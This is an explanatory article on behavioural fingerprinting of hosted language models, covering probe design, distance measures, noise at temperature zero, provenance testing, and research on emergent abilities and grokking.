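# Behavioural fingerprints of AI models that keep changing: sudden capability changes, drift and outdated references

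## What a behavioural fingerprint is and how one is taken

A behavioural fingerprint of an AI model is a statistical record of how the model answers a fixed set of questions. A user stores the record, asks the same questions again later and compares the two sets of answers. If they differ by more than chance would explain, a different or altered model is probably answering. This check is useful to people who rent a model over the internet, because they pay for a named model but cannot see which one is answering. But a fingerprint describes only one version of a model at one time, and providers often replace, retrain and move their models.

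The models in question are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, turn the text so far into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that the operator or the user chooses. The program samples one token, meaning it draws the token at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and at temperature 0 the program always takes that token. At temperature 1 the same question can get different answers, in proportions that depend on the weights. A tester can learn little about those proportions from one short answer, and so has to collect many.

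Most users never hold a model's weights, because the provider keeps them on its own machines and offers an endpoint, an online address that accepts a prompt under a given model name and returns text. The model runs on a serving stack of hardware, software and settings, and much of this stack can alter the answers. Operators often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save money, or add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's words. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) add caching, routing between machines and the low-level code that does the arithmetic, and note that such factors can make answers vary even at temperature 0.

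How much an outsider can measure depends on their access to the model. White-box access includes the weights, grey-box access provides the output text and the probabilities of its tokens, and black-box access provides only the text. Only a fraction of public endpoints return token probabilities, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, so a widely usable fingerprint has to rely on the text alone.

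Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. When Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) tried this in *LLMmap*, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered that it was GPT-4, and SOLAR-10.7B answered that it was GPT-3. Only one of the models they tested gave its exact version. They attributed most of the false answers to training on text written by other companies' models. An operator can also use the system prompt to tell a model to give any name.

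A fingerprint differs from a watermark, which the owner embeds in a model on purpose. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reserves "fingerprint" for traits that a model has without anyone adding them. It also reports that the literature uses the terms inconsistently, with the same technique called "instructional fingerprinting" in one paper and "backdoor watermarking" in another.

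### Enrolment

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) describes a particularly simple fingerprint, which relies on language models being bad at choosing randomly. Across thirty requests for a random number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o split its answers among 42, 37 and 57, Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47, Llama 3.3 favoured 53, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time.

The full set of probes (prompts sent to measure behaviour) has ten tasks of this sort, including naming a letter, a colour, an animal or a city and flipping a coin. Bruckner put each task in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 combinations, or cells. For each cell he queried the model 30 times at temperature 1, or 15 times if the model was expensive, with a system prompt requiring a one-word answer. A program then stripped punctuation and converted Arabic and Chinese numerals, so that the same number counted as the same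 answer in any script. The fingerprint is the set of 40 tallies, one per cell, of how often each answer came up.

Enrolment means taking a fingerprint from a deployment that the tester trusts, such as the developer's own endpoint, and storing it as the reference fingerprint. Bruckner took fingerprints of 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The 326,047 responses cost $34.44, about 21 cents a model.

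The method works because the tallies are lopsided. In the median cell, the most common answer made up 71% of the responses. The entropy, a measure of unpredictability, was 1 bit, the same as for one toss of a fair coin, compared with 6.64 bits for an even choice among a hundred numbers. Bruckner had to leave out models whose reasoning cannot be switched off, because they write out intermediate working before they answer, so their final word comes from a different process than a direct one-word reply.

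### Distance and threshold

At a later check, the tester sends the same probes to the endpoint under suspicion, tallies the answers and measures how far the new tallies lie from the stored ones. Bruckner's measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It blends the two distributions half and half and asks how far, on average, each departs from the blend. For distributions P and Q with the blend M = ½(P + Q),

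JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)),

and the sum runs over all answers x that occur in P. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for two that share no answer. Suppose that one model always replies 42, while another replies 42 half the time and 47 the other half. The blend gives 42 a share of three quarters, the two KL terms come to about 0.415 and 0.208, and the divergence is about 0.31. The distance between two fingerprints is the average of this figure over all cells in which both models gave at least ten valid answers.

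Interpreting a distance of 0.31 requires knowing what distances are normal. Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves by taking alternate repetitions. The median distance between halves was 0.140, although nothing had changed between them, because two sets of fifteen draws from the same distribution rarely have the same proportions. This median is the noise floor, and smaller differences can be ignored. The median distance was 0.463 between different models and 0.227 for the same model at two providers, so a change of provider moves a typical fingerprint about a quarter of the way from the noise floor towards a different model.

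Of the 34 pairs of providers serving the same model that Bruckner could compare, ten were further apart than the most similar 5% of different-model pairs. The largest distance, 0.716, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of a small Llama model. One provider may be serving a quantised copy, an updated version or a different model, but the distance alone does not show which.

The tester sets a threshold τ and accepts the endpoint's claim if the distance is no greater than τ. A stricter threshold accepts fewer substitutes but causes more false alarms, in which a genuine model is rejected. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake occur at the same rate. Bruckner's was 7.3%, over 165 genuine comparisons and 27,060 comparisons between different models. At that threshold, about 12 of the 165 models would have failed a test against the other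 half of their own answers, and about one substitute in fourteen would have passed.

That is a respectable figure for one-word answers, but far fewer than 93% of alarms would be right if substitutions were rare. If one endpoint in a hundred served the wrong model, a thousand checks at this threshold would catch about nine of the ten substitutes and raise about seventy false alarms. Using fewer probes is cheaper but increases the error rate, which was 23.3% with a single cell and 10.6% with eight.

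The 7.3% also came from a comparison made under favourable conditions. Both halves of a genuine pair came from the same collection period and the same mix of providers, so nothing had time to change between them. When the reference came from a different provider than the answers under test, the area under the curve (AUC) fell from 0.971 to 0.880. The AUC here is the chance that a random genuine pair lies closer together than a random impostor pair, and guessing would give 0.5.

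Drift over time is the larger worry. Bruckner warns that fingerprints change as models are updated, so testers must refresh their references. His study measured short-term stability but not drift over months. He also excluded the model names most likely to change in behaviour, such as preview endpoints and "latest" aliases, which always point to a developer's newest version. The published error rates therefore apply to models that were meant to stay the same.

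Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, so the tallies preserve some trace of ancestry. But the fingerprint of Nvidia's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented derivative of Meta's Llama 3.3, lay closer to Alibaba's Qwen models than to any Llama. Bruckner attributes this to heavy post-training, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, though he did not test the explanation and this is a single case. If post-training can separate the fingerprints of a parent and its derivative, it could presumably also separate those of two versions under one name.

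### Three questions of sameness

Whether the Nemotron result counts as a failure depends on what the tester wanted to know, because researchers use "fingerprint" for tests with different aims. A model's owner may want to know whether someone else's model derives from theirs. A user may want to know which known model an application runs on. A customer who has already tested a model may only want to know whether anything at its endpoint has changed since.

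Ownership is the oldest concern. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) describe a startup that downloads another company's model, fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on new data) and claims to have built it from scratch. Their test counts how often the two models continue a prompt with the same token. No fixed share of matches proves descent, because the share depends on the amount of fine-tuning. They therefore compare it with how often the suspect model matches unrelated models. On benchmarks of more than 600 models, 90–95% of the derivations the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of those that existed. They concede that extensive modification can reduce the resemblance until the test misses it, which fits what happened to Nemotron.

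A test of whether one model descends from another should therefore ignore anything a new owner is likely to change. To this end, *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice exam questions, selected from 3,000, that the original model gets wrong. The model prefers its wrong answer by a wide margin over the next option, whatever order the options appear in, and an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. Shared errors are therefore good evidence of common origin, and the wide margin makes the answers less likely to change when the weights shift slightly. In one example, a fine-tuned descendant of Qwen-2.5-7B repeated 39 of the 40 answers, while an unrelated model repeated 10. The method reached an AUC of 0.967 over 770 pairs of models.

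LLMmap, the system of Pasquini and colleagues, is for users who want to know which known model is answering them. It sends eight queries, including one that asks who created the model and one that makes a harmful request, since models word their refusals differently. The designers looked for queries that different models answer differently but any one model answers consistently, whatever the system prompt, the temperature or the documents an application supplies. They trained a classifier on simulated applications and tested it on configurations that were not in the training data. It identified the correct model version from 42 candidates 95.3% of the time. On the ownership benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, LLMmap had an AUC of only 0.665, but this reflects the change of task more than the quality of the system, which was not designed to detect whether one model descends from another.

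LLMmap identifies a model regardless of its configuration, which suits its own purpose but is a defect for others. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator who has assessed a model and wants to know whether the assessed configuration is still in use. This matters because a different system prompt can make the same weights safer or more harmful. When Richardeau and colleagues tried LLMmap on models whose weights had been edited to disable refusals, it generally labelled them as the originals. That result would satisfy an owner looking for copies, but a regulator relying on it would not learn that refusals had been disabled.

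FLIPS prompts the model for a random binary sequence of up to 500 symbols and computes 57 statistics on it, 31 of them from a standard suite for testing random-number generators. Models are bad at producing random sequences, and the pattern of their failures depends on the weights, system prompt, temperature and quantisation. The benchmark contained 237 configurations of 25 models. With 32 queries, FLIPS identified the right configuration 77% of the time, while LLMmap, retrained for the task, reached 33% at best. FLIPS rarely misidentified the underlying model, and most of its errors were between configurations of the same model that differed in system prompt or quantisation.

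FLIPS did much worse on configurations missing from its catalogue. When Richardeau and colleagues withheld a tenth of the configurations from the catalogue, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from them as new, and only 23% of all the samples it flagged as new came from them. In nine cases out of ten, the nearest known configuration differed from the missing one in a single attribute. This weakness matters for models that keep changing, because when a provider edits an endpoint's system prompt, the new configuration closely resembles the one already in the catalogue.

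A customer who only wants to know whether an endpoint has changed doesn't need a catalogue, because they can compare the endpoint with its own past. The probes useful for this are the ones Zhang and colleagues would discard. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the weights changes the answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses token probabilities and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. At that sensitivity, a harmless change of hardware may trigger the same alarm as a new model. Bruckner's threshold is set between the two extremes, so that it ignores most changes of provider but catches most substitutions.

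## Measuring a difference against a model's normal variation

A distance of 0.15 would be unremarkable in Bruckner's test, where the noise floor was 0.140, but it would prove a change in a model that always gave identical answers. A variance-based fingerprint therefore stores, for each probe, the distribution of the model's answers and an estimate, made from repeated samples, of how much that distribution varies while the model stays the same. At a later check, the tester divides the new difference by this normal variation, or works out how often an unchanged model would produce a difference as large. The term "variance-based fingerprint" has no fixed meaning in the literature. Here it covers any method that works this way, including Bruckner's tallies but not a list of single answers checked for mismatches.

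### Sources of variation

Two sets of answers can differ because of random token sampling, changes in prompt wording, differences in how the serving stack handled the prompts, or a change of model. To detect a change of model, a tester needs to know how much of the difference the other three causes could have produced on their own.

Of these sources of variation, sampling is the easiest to estimate because its size can be calculated with a formula. If a model says "yes" with probability p, the share of "yes" among n independent answers has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), so collecting four times as many answers halves it.

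Rewording a prompt can affect a model's answers more than resampling does. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. They measured sampling noise by repeating one prompt with ten random seeds, and the effect of wording by using 30 versions of the system prompt that varied in tone and persona. They then added the two standard deviations and compared the sum with the spread of the models' average answers. The sum was larger than the spread for 49 of the 117 valid pairs of a model and a question (42%). Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding standard deviations somewhat overstates the noise if the two sources are independent. However, they counted sampling noise as zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because they could not vary its seed, which could understate the noise for that model. Its answer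 on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed under 25 of 29 rewordings.

A tester can avoid most of this noise by repeating every probe word for word, but a dishonest provider could then learn to recognise the probes and send them to the genuine model. Bruckner suggests using fresh paraphrases at each check, but leaves testing whether a model's tallies remain stable under paraphrasing to future work. Nguyen and Ahmad's results suggest that they might not, at least for questions of opinion. Exact repetition also does not protect against changes to the provider's own system prompt.

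Changing the language has a milder effect. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven psychological questionnaires, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Repeated runs of one model gave much more similar results than runs of different models. Switching language shifted a model's profile, but the model remained identifiable.

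Shao and colleagues also treated missing answers as part of the profile. The models gave no valid answer to 17.2% of the items in English and 9.5% in Chinese, and the rate for individual models ranged from 2% to 38%. Bruckner leaves refusals out of his fingerprint so that a change in a provider's safety measures does not affect it. A customer who has tested how a model refuses would probably want refusals included.

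### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The same prompt can get different answers even at temperature 0, which removes the random draw. Bruckner repeated each of his questions three times at this setting. The answers agreed in 90.4% of cells when they came from a single provider, and in 84.5% when he pooled providers.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101.

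A model's scores are computed from many such sums, and the order of addition can change from one request to the next. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers save time by processing several users' requests together in a batch, and that the low-level code divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied for first place, a change in the last digit can decide which one is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. The model continues from that token, so the rest of a long answer can differ.

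The calculation may still be repeatable for any given batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes the variation to the customer's request landing in a different batch each time. Batch sizes depend on how busy the service is, so an endpoint's answers may vary with the time of day even if the provider has changed nothing.

Operators can prevent this by using code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but it runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the serving program SGLang, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. Because of the slowdown, a customer can't assume that a provider uses such code.

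Rounding may also matter at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats its effect as a shift in token probabilities, which would also change how often each answer is drawn at random. Such a shift can affect every answer collected in one session, so collecting more answers in that session reduces the sampling noise but does not remove the shift.

### The standardised difference

For a probe with two possible answers, the tester can compare the share of "yes" at enrolment, p₀, with the share at a later check, p₁. The standardised difference is

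z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p₀(1−p₀)/n₀ + p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + σ² )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of answers and σ is the standard deviation that the serving stack adds to the difference. The result states the change as a multiple of the normal variation.

In an invented example, a model answers "yes" 60 times out of 100 at enrolment and 75 times out of 100 later. Sampling alone gives this difference of 0.15 a standard deviation of about 0.065, so z is about 2.3, and an unchanged model would produce a difference this large in either direction about 2% of the time. If serving noise contributes a further standard deviation of 0.05, the combined figure is √(0.065² + 0.05²), or about 0.082. z then drops to about 1.8, which an unchanged model would reach about 7% of the time. A tester who reports a change whenever the chance is below 5% would therefore report one here only if they ignored the serving noise.

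A larger sample does not solve this problem. With 1,000 answers on each side and the same shares, z would be about 7.3 if the tester ignored serving noise and 2.8 if the tester allowed for it, and no number of answers could raise the second figure above 3. Ignoring serving noise also becomes riskier as the sample grows. With 1,000 answers on each side, a shift of 0.05 caused only by the serving stack would give a z of about 2.3 if the tester allowed only for sampling.

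The tester can estimate σ by enrolling the model several times on different days. A single session, however long, would not show how much the model varies between days. Suppose each day's fingerprint has 100 answers and the daily share of "yes" has a standard deviation of 0.06, which is a variance of 0.0036. Sampling accounts for 0.0024 of that variance, which leaves 0.0012 for the serving stack. The difference between two days includes the serving stack's variance twice, so σ is √0.0024, or about 0.05.

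### The energy distance

A comparison of averages misses some changes. Suppose that a model always replies 50 when asked for a number, and that its successor replies 40 half the time and 60 the other half. The average is still 50, although the two never give the same answer. The energy distance detects such cases because it compares whole distributions:

2E|X − Y| − E|X − X′| − E|Y − Y′|

Here X and X′ are two independent answers from the reference, Y and Y′ are two independent answers from the later check, and E denotes an average over all possible answers. The term E|X − Y| is the average distance between an old answer and a new one. The term E|X − X′| is the average distance between two old answers, which measures how scattered the reference was, and E|Y − Y′| measures the same for the new answers. The formula doubles the average distance between the two sets and subtracts the scatter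 within each.

In the example, an old and a new answer always differ by 10, which is counted twice and contributes 20. Two old answers never differ, while two new answers differ by 20 half the time, or by 10 on average. The energy distance is therefore 20 − 0 − 10 = 10. If the successor had kept replying 50, all three terms would be zero.

*Energy distance* (Rizzo and Székely, 2016) states that the measure is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical. This holds for ordinary straight-line distance, but *Two-Sample Testing with Missing Data via Energy Distance* (2025) points out that it does not hold for every distance measure. Text therefore needs preparation. Leshin and colleagues, whose monitoring service adds up the energy distances of its probes, first turn each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model computes so that similar texts get similar lists.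 Energy distance cannot detect any change that the embedding does not register.

For yes-or-no answers coded as 1 and 0, the formula reduces to 2(p₁ − p₀)². The change from 60% to 75% gives only 0.045, but that is more than four times the average of about 0.01 for two samples of 100 answers from an unchanged model that says "yes" 60% of the time. *PTED* (2026) notes that the energy distance has no reference scale of its own and proposes a permutation test. The test pools the answers, repeatedly divides them at random into two groups and counts how often the random groups are at least as far apart as the real ones. This shows whether sampling could explain the difference. It does not account for serving noise that affects a whole session, because the shuffling mixes the sessions together, so a harmless shift between two days can still look like a change of model.

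### How much of the variation belongs to the model

These methods can identify a model only if it has habits of its own that go beyond random noise. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured how large those habits are. They asked ten models with downloadable weights to rate words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or funny a word is. The vocabulary exceeded 100,000 words, and each model rated each word five times at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings in all. They split every rating into parts:

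y = μ + τ + β + ι + ε

Here μ is the overall average, τ is how much higher or lower models in general rate this word, β is one model's tendency to rate everything high or low, ι is that model's particular response to this word, and ε is the variation between repetitions. Suppose the average rating for excitement is 5, models in general rate "thunder" 2 points higher, and one model rates all words half a point lower than the others. That model should then give "thunder" 6.5. If its ratings of the word average 7.5, ι is the additional point. If it answers 8 once, ε is the remaining half point.

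On average, the models' shared response to a word accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and a model's particular response to a word accounted for 16.9%. General bias and noise between repetitions made up the other 51%. The model-specific share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. To check whether their method could produce such figures by accident, Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings with no model-specific responses, and the estimated model-specific share stayed below 0.033%.

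A model's deviations on one scale were also easier to predict from its own deviations on the other 13 than from another model's, by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. A share of 17% is enough for a fingerprint because the noise between repetitions shrinks as answers accumulate, while the model's own response to a word remains. The range between scales is wide, so the choice of probes matters a great deal.

Kriegmair and Wulff used a single prompt template for each scale, so part of what they attribute to a model may be its reaction to a particular wording. They also ran the models on only one kind of hardware. Because they examined each model at only one time, the 16.9% describes how models differ from one another and can't show how long a given model's habits last.

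### References at several decoding settings

A fingerprint can also change because someone altered the decoding settings, which control how the program draws tokens. These settings include temperature and top-p, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared 41 snapshots (versions of a model with fixed weights) using a distance from 0 to 1. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a snapshot by 0.975 on average, more than the average distance of 0.943 between two models of the same family. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because two independent batches of answers from the same snapshot at the same settings were already 0.728 apart. However, the distances kept the same order when Hu and colleagues doubled the number of answers.

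To solve this, they store eight reference fingerprints for each snapshot, taken at temperatures and top-p values between 0.7 and 1, and assign an unknown endpoint to the snapshot with the nearest reference. Each fingerprint consists of four answers to each of 20 prompts. The distance between fingerprints is the maximum mean discrepancy. Like the energy distance, it compares answers between and within the two sets, but it uses a measure of similarity instead of distance.

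Hu and colleagues tested 115 snapshots at 36 combinations of settings, many of them lower than any in the references. The nearest reference belonged to the right snapshot 81.3% of the time, compared with 73.7% for the best earlier method and 0.9% for guessing. A classifier trained on the same references reached 89.9%. In a smaller test with 30 snapshots, using eight references instead of one raised the classifier's accuracy from 82.2% to 99.0%, but required eight times as many answers for enrolment.

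They also derived how much sampling noise inflates the distance between two fingerprints. The expected squared distance is the true squared distance plus V/R for each fingerprint, where V is the variance of the model's answers and R is the number of answers per prompt. A model with more varied answers therefore looks further from every reference, including its own, and collecting more answers per prompt reduces this error. With 80 answers from an endpoint, the classifier was right 92.4% of the time when each answer was to a different prompt, and 99.8% of the time when there were 16 answers to each of five prompts. This is consistent with *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), which found that on ordinary benchmarks, variation among answers to the same question typically added more noise to a comparison of two models than the choice of questions did.

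Like FLIPS, the method is much weaker when the right answer is missing from the catalogue, as it is for a newly released version. With a distance threshold set to accept about 95% of known snapshots, it also accepted 83.5% of unknown ones, and adding a trained filter only reduced this to 52.2%. Because it covers many settings, it also shares LLMmap's drawback that it may not alert a customer to a change in configuration.

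### What a stored fingerprint assumes

All of these methods compare new answers with an earlier record. The comparison is sound only under four assumptions, and a sudden capability change can violate several of them at once. One assumption is that the typical answers don't change for as long as the model counts as the same. If they change without a substitution, the tester will wrongly conclude that one occurred.

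The spread of the answers must also stay constant, because a threshold set at enrolment reflects the spread at that time. If a model's answers become more varied, two samples from it will differ more and the old threshold will cause false alarms. If they become more uniform, the threshold will be looser than necessary and may miss a real change.

The probes must also remain informative. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes two kinds of uninformative question. A request for a romantic poem gets very different answers from the same model, while nearly every model gives the same answer when asked who won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics. A good probe falls between these extremes, but which questions do so depends on the models. A question that distinguished last year's versions may get the same answer from all of this year's.

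Finally, the noise present when the reference is recorded has to be representative of the noise at later checks. A reference recorded in a single quiet hour contains almost no variation from server load, so an unchanged model may appear to have changed when the tester checks it at a busy time. Recording the reference over several days, and through every provider that may later serve the model, reduces this risk, but it cannot capture variation from hardware installed later.

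## Sudden capability changes, and when a deployed model can undergo one

Language models get better at predicting text at a steady and fairly predictable rate as developers make them larger and train them for longer. On some tasks, however, success stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply. Such a rise matters for a stored fingerprint only if it can reach an endpoint that customers already use. Researchers have argued since 2022 about what causes these rises, and the causes determine how a customer could encounter one.

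*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability. Smaller models lack the ability and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones. The success rate stays at the level of guessing until scale reaches some threshold, then rises well above that level. The paper's main measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 2 × 10²² operations and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ operations.

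Each point on these graphs is a separate model, so the graphs compare models of different sizes and do not show any single model changing over time. Wei and colleagues also caution that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, since better training data may lower it.

### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a task has ten steps that must all be right, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰.

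| Success per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 is twice as large as the one from 0.80 to 0.95, but it barely shows in the last column. A researcher who scores only complete answers would see almost no change and then a sudden jump, while one who counts wrong steps would see steady progress in the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real steps are not independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

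"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in capability can come from how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the score counted wrong tokens instead of fully correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement as models got larger. The paper also used longer tests, because short ones usually miss rare successes. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred problems. With enough problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

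Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at abilities that others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the cases appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. They could also create jumps deliberately by choosing how to score a model. For example, they took a set of image networks whose reconstruction errors shrank smoothly as network size increased. When they counted only the images with errors below a chosen limit, the ability to reconstruct pictures seemed to appear suddenly.

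Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models were already assigning more probability to the correct answers while their scores were still near guessing. But they thought scoring explained the jumps at most partly, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied by rescoring multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

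The Brier score can also be misleading, because it can improve without any gain in ability, according to *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). With four options that are correct equally often, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets a better (lower) score of 0.75, although both ignore the question. A smooth curve on this score therefore does not prove that the ability itself grew smoothly.

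Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the analysis produced some of the reported emergent abilities, not that language models can't have any. They also accepted that the best scoring rule depends on what people want from the model. A customer who needs all ten steps done correctly would find a rise from 11% to 60% very useful, even though the individual steps improved only modestly.

### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

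Some jumps remain even when the measure has no threshold. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked individual models through training using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. One task was to predict the next token in a repeating sequence.

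Baherwani and colleagues found that the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then jumped between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000 steps. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses for a prediction. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier model recovered most of the missing performance, so it had lacked little besides those patterns.

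An older experiment supports a causal link between internal changes and new abilities. Olsson and colleagues, whose work is described in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), studied induction heads, which let a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Induction heads form within a narrow window of training, and the model's ability to learn from its context improves sharply in the same window. When the researchers altered the network's design so that induction heads could form in a single layer, one-layer models gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier than usual.

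The evidence is strongest for small models and simple tasks. Baherwani and colleagues tested no model above a billion parameters and mostly judged each ability on a single prompt. They found that chance plays a large part in whether and when a model learns an ability. Some of the smallest models never learned to continue the repeated sequence. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did, but at different times.

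In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attributed sudden capability changes mainly to this randomness. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, repeated the training with 200 random seeds, and tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned a general method and one of models that mostly failed. The clusters remained when they replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous measure of error. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

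This explains how a gradual trend can produce a sudden jump. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 42% chance of seeing the ability appear (0.7 × 0.6) and a 12% chance of seeing it disappear (0.3 × 0.4). In the remaining 46% of cases, both models succeed or both fail, so the developer sees no change even though the underlying success rate doubled.

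Zhao and colleagues found similar clusters in Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Training it from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its final attention layer and its output layer with 80 different seeds and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at least 25%. Much of what emerged was the ability to follow a format, a smaller achievement than the rise in scores might suggest.

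A model's size does, however, fix some thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that requires a minimum number of layers at a given difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also found a minimum in their addition task. Models with one layer failed however wide they were, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so the size at which an ability first appears in a single series of models may be a poor guide to the size it requires.

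### Grokking

A model can also start to succeed on new examples long after it appears to have finished learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of artificial calculations and held some entries back for testing. Some networks fitted their training examples early but did no better than guessing on the held-back entries, then reached 100% accuracy on them after much more training. The researchers called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

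Researchers later analysed networks that had grokked modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that these networks first memorise the answers. During the long plateau, a mechanism that computes the sum using trigonometry gradually grows alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy jumps once this mechanism is complete and further training has removed the memorised answers.

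*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that even grokking often looks less striking on a graph of error than on a graph of accuracy. This weakens grokking as evidence of an abrupt change, but the long delay between fitting the training examples and generalising still needs an explanation.

It is less certain whether the large models that people rent learn in this way. Power and colleagues trained their networks on the same few examples many times, whereas language models are trained on an enormous amount of text with little repetition. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay between a model's exposure to a critical phrase and its learning of the grammar involved, for five grammatical phenomena. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that no study has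 yet shown that the numerical results from grokking experiments apply to large-scale training.

### The dispute in 2026

The disagreement is narrower than it was in 2023. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and inside models during single training runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. Both descriptions are fair, because there is now good evidence that some abrupt changes are real, but any particular claim of emergence could still be a product of its scoring rule.

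*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks for claims of sudden capability change. A researcher should replace the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove any worked examples from them, and look for an internal measure that starts to change before the visible jump. A claim that passes all these checks is much stronger than one based on a single graph.

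Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect an abrupt change inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes some controlled experiments in which many attention heads improved gradually and their contributions added up to a sharp transition, so a search for one component that had suddenly changed would have found nothing.

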